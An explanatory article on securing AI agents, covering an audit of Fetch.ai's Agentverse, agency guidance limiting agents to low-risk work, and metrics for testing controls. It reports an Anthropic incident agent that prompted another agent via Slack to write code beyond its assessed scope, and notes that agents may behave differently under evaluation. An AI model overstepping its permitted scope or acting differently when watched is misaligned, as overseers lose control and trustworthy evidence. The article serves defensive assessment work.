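Agentverse is a cloud platform from Fetch.ai where developers host agents and find other people's. More than 36,000 agents were registered there in early 2026, though not all of them were necessarily active. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, tested the platform against its documentation, which listed about 204 API endpoints (addresses that programs can call). They found 29 endpoints that worked fully with an ordinary access token and 15 that needed further authentication or parameters. Some of the others didn't exist yet.

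They list 62 missing capabilities, eight of them in security and governance. Three of these eight would matter a great deal to the procurement agent:

- **Shared secrets.** Agentverse stores secrets for each account, not for each agent. If a company ran its procurement agent and a public question-answering agent under one account, both could reach the payment system's key. An attacker who hijacked the public agent might then make payments.
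- **No policy engine.** The platform has no place to declare what an agent may do, so each developer has to write the rules into the agent's own code. One developer may forget a rule that another remembered.
- **No permanent audit trail.** Developers can read only a rolling window of recent logs. If nobody notices a fraudulent payment until the window has moved on, the platform's record of it is gone.

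Dey and Viradecha, of OpenHub Research in Thailand, say they worked independently of Fetch.ai and disclose that they used AI tools for the research and writing. They call the platform the strongest decentralised foundation available, so hostility is unlikely to explain the long list of gaps they report.

An outside audit can miss protections that a platform doesn't document. The paper reports that Agentverse has no isolation between agents, but Fetch.ai might have some that customers can't see. The paper also praises the platform's cryptographic identities for making actions attributable, then lists the lack of cryptographic proof linking an action to an agent as a gap. Both could be true if agents have keys and the platform keeps no signed record of what they do, but the paper doesn't explain this.

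The findings describe one platform at one point in time, and the platform is changing. Dey and Viradecha credit Amazon, Microsoft and Google with more mature access controls, although they didn't audit those companies' platforms in the same way. The case is good evidence that a popular platform can lack basic controls, but we can infer little from it about how common this is.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

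The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They reason that agents may behave unexpectedly, risks combine in ways that are hard to predict, and standards are immature. They also say that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which makes it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They add that a company can sometimes remove a repetitive process altogether, which may be less risky than automating it.

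Clinton argues that when a security team refuses to approve agents, employees connect them anyway, and the company then has no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. Clinton would approve an agent after asking what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and for whom, how much damage it could cause, and whether the company can see its actions.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Clinton also recommends starting with low-risk agents, and the agencies recommend gradual expansion, not a ban. Their guidance describes how several agents and a person should approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. They disagree about whether a company can judge today that an agent with sensitive access is safe enough.

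Clinton's main example supports both sides. Anthropic built an agent to help with technical incidents by reading production logs, posting in Slack and drafting documents. In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix before any person was there. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

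Clinton rightly concludes that the controls worked. But the original assessment had limited the agent to writing documents and Slack messages, and a Slack message was enough to get code written. The agencies could reasonably cite this as a risk assessment that went out of date without any change to the agent's permissions. According to the assessment, the agent also reads no untrusted content. That may be too generous, because production logs often contain text from outsiders, such as the address in a failed web request.

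Some simple arithmetic shows what evidence would help. Suppose that employees ask to use 50 agents for sensitive work. An approved agent has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, and an unapproved one has a 10% chance:

```
Approve all 50:               50 x 0.02 = 1 incident a year
Refuse all, 10 go ahead:      10 x 0.10 = 1 incident a year
Refuse all, 25 go ahead:      25 x 0.10 = 2.5 incidents a year
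```

Refusal is worse if more than a fifth of the employees ignore it, assuming that incidents do equal harm and that approval ends unapproved use. If the true risk of an approved agent were 8%, refusal would be worse only if more than 40 of the 50 ignored it. Neither side supplies these numbers, since Clinton gives no count of unapproved agents and the agencies' scenarios are hypothetical. A company could collect some of the evidence by searching its network traffic and login approvals for unknown agents before and after a policy change, and by recording incidents for each approved agent.

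Clinton's argument also depends on whether employees can get round a refusal. Anyone can paste a contract into an agent on a personal laptop, so an approved and monitored alternative makes sense for that kind of use. But an employee usually can't connect an agent to the payment system without an administrator's help. For systems like that, a company can follow the agencies' advice without causing much hidden use.

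### Why a completed checklist is weak evidence

Suppose the procurement agent's company reports that 38 of its 40 registered agents, or 95%, have their own identities. A search then finds 20 more agents that nobody registered, all using employees' logins. The true figure is 38 of 60, or 63%. With either figure, the company would answer "yes" to a checklist question about whether it gives its agents separate identities.

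Separate controls can also leave different agents unprotected. If four controls each cover 90% of a company's agents and each misses a different 10%, only 60% of the agents have all four. An attacker needs only one agent from the other 40%, and an old one that nobody maintains may be easier to find.

Even full coverage doesn't show that a control works. If the agent still has an old key that bypasses the payment proxy, reviewing the proxy's configuration wouldn't reveal the problem, but trying to make a payment with the key would reveal it in minutes.

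Checklists are still useful for finding controls that are missing altogether. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, written for the assurance company LRQA, Beard welcomes the standard as a practical, vendor-neutral way to verify how organisations build and run AI systems. Its value for verification depends on whether the assessor carries out the tests. Clinton similarly advises asking suppliers to show each control working in the customer's own systems.

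### What a stronger assessment would measure

A better assessment would count how many agents each control covers and then attack the controls. It might include these metrics:

| Area | Metric | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Share of running agents in the register | Search networks and login records for agents |
| Identity and authority | Share of actions traceable to an agent and a requester | Pick log entries at random |
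| Models, packages and skills | Share of agents running only approved versions | Compare hashes on live systems |
| Tools | Share of altered tool definitions blocked | Alter some on a test server |
| Rules on actions | Share of forbidden requests refused | Send them directly to the enforcement point and to the systems behind it |
| Other agents | Share of false reports that lead to an action | Have a test agent send some |
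| Detection | Share of staged incidents noticed, and the time taken | Stage incidents without warning the reviewers |
| Response | Time until every system refuses a revoked agent | Revoke a test agent and keep calling |

Testers should send the forbidden requests themselves when they test the rules, rather than rely on the agent to make them. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. If the tester sends the requests, the result depends only on the controls. Separate tests with the agent can then show how often it attempts something forbidden.

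According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide recommends measuring two things before any other investment in detection: dwell time, which is how long an anomaly lasts before a person notices it, and the share of alerts that somebody investigates. Both measures can be misleading, because a company can increase the share it investigates by generating fewer alerts, and average dwell time leaves out incidents that nobody notices. If a company stages ten incidents and its staff notice seven, with a median delay of 20 minutes, it should report the three misses as prominently as the 20 minutes.

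The number of tests matters too. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 300 all fail, the upper limit falls to about 1%. These limits apply only to attacks like those tested, so the assessors should keep adding new kinds and repeat the tests whenever the company changes an agent's model, tools or permissions.
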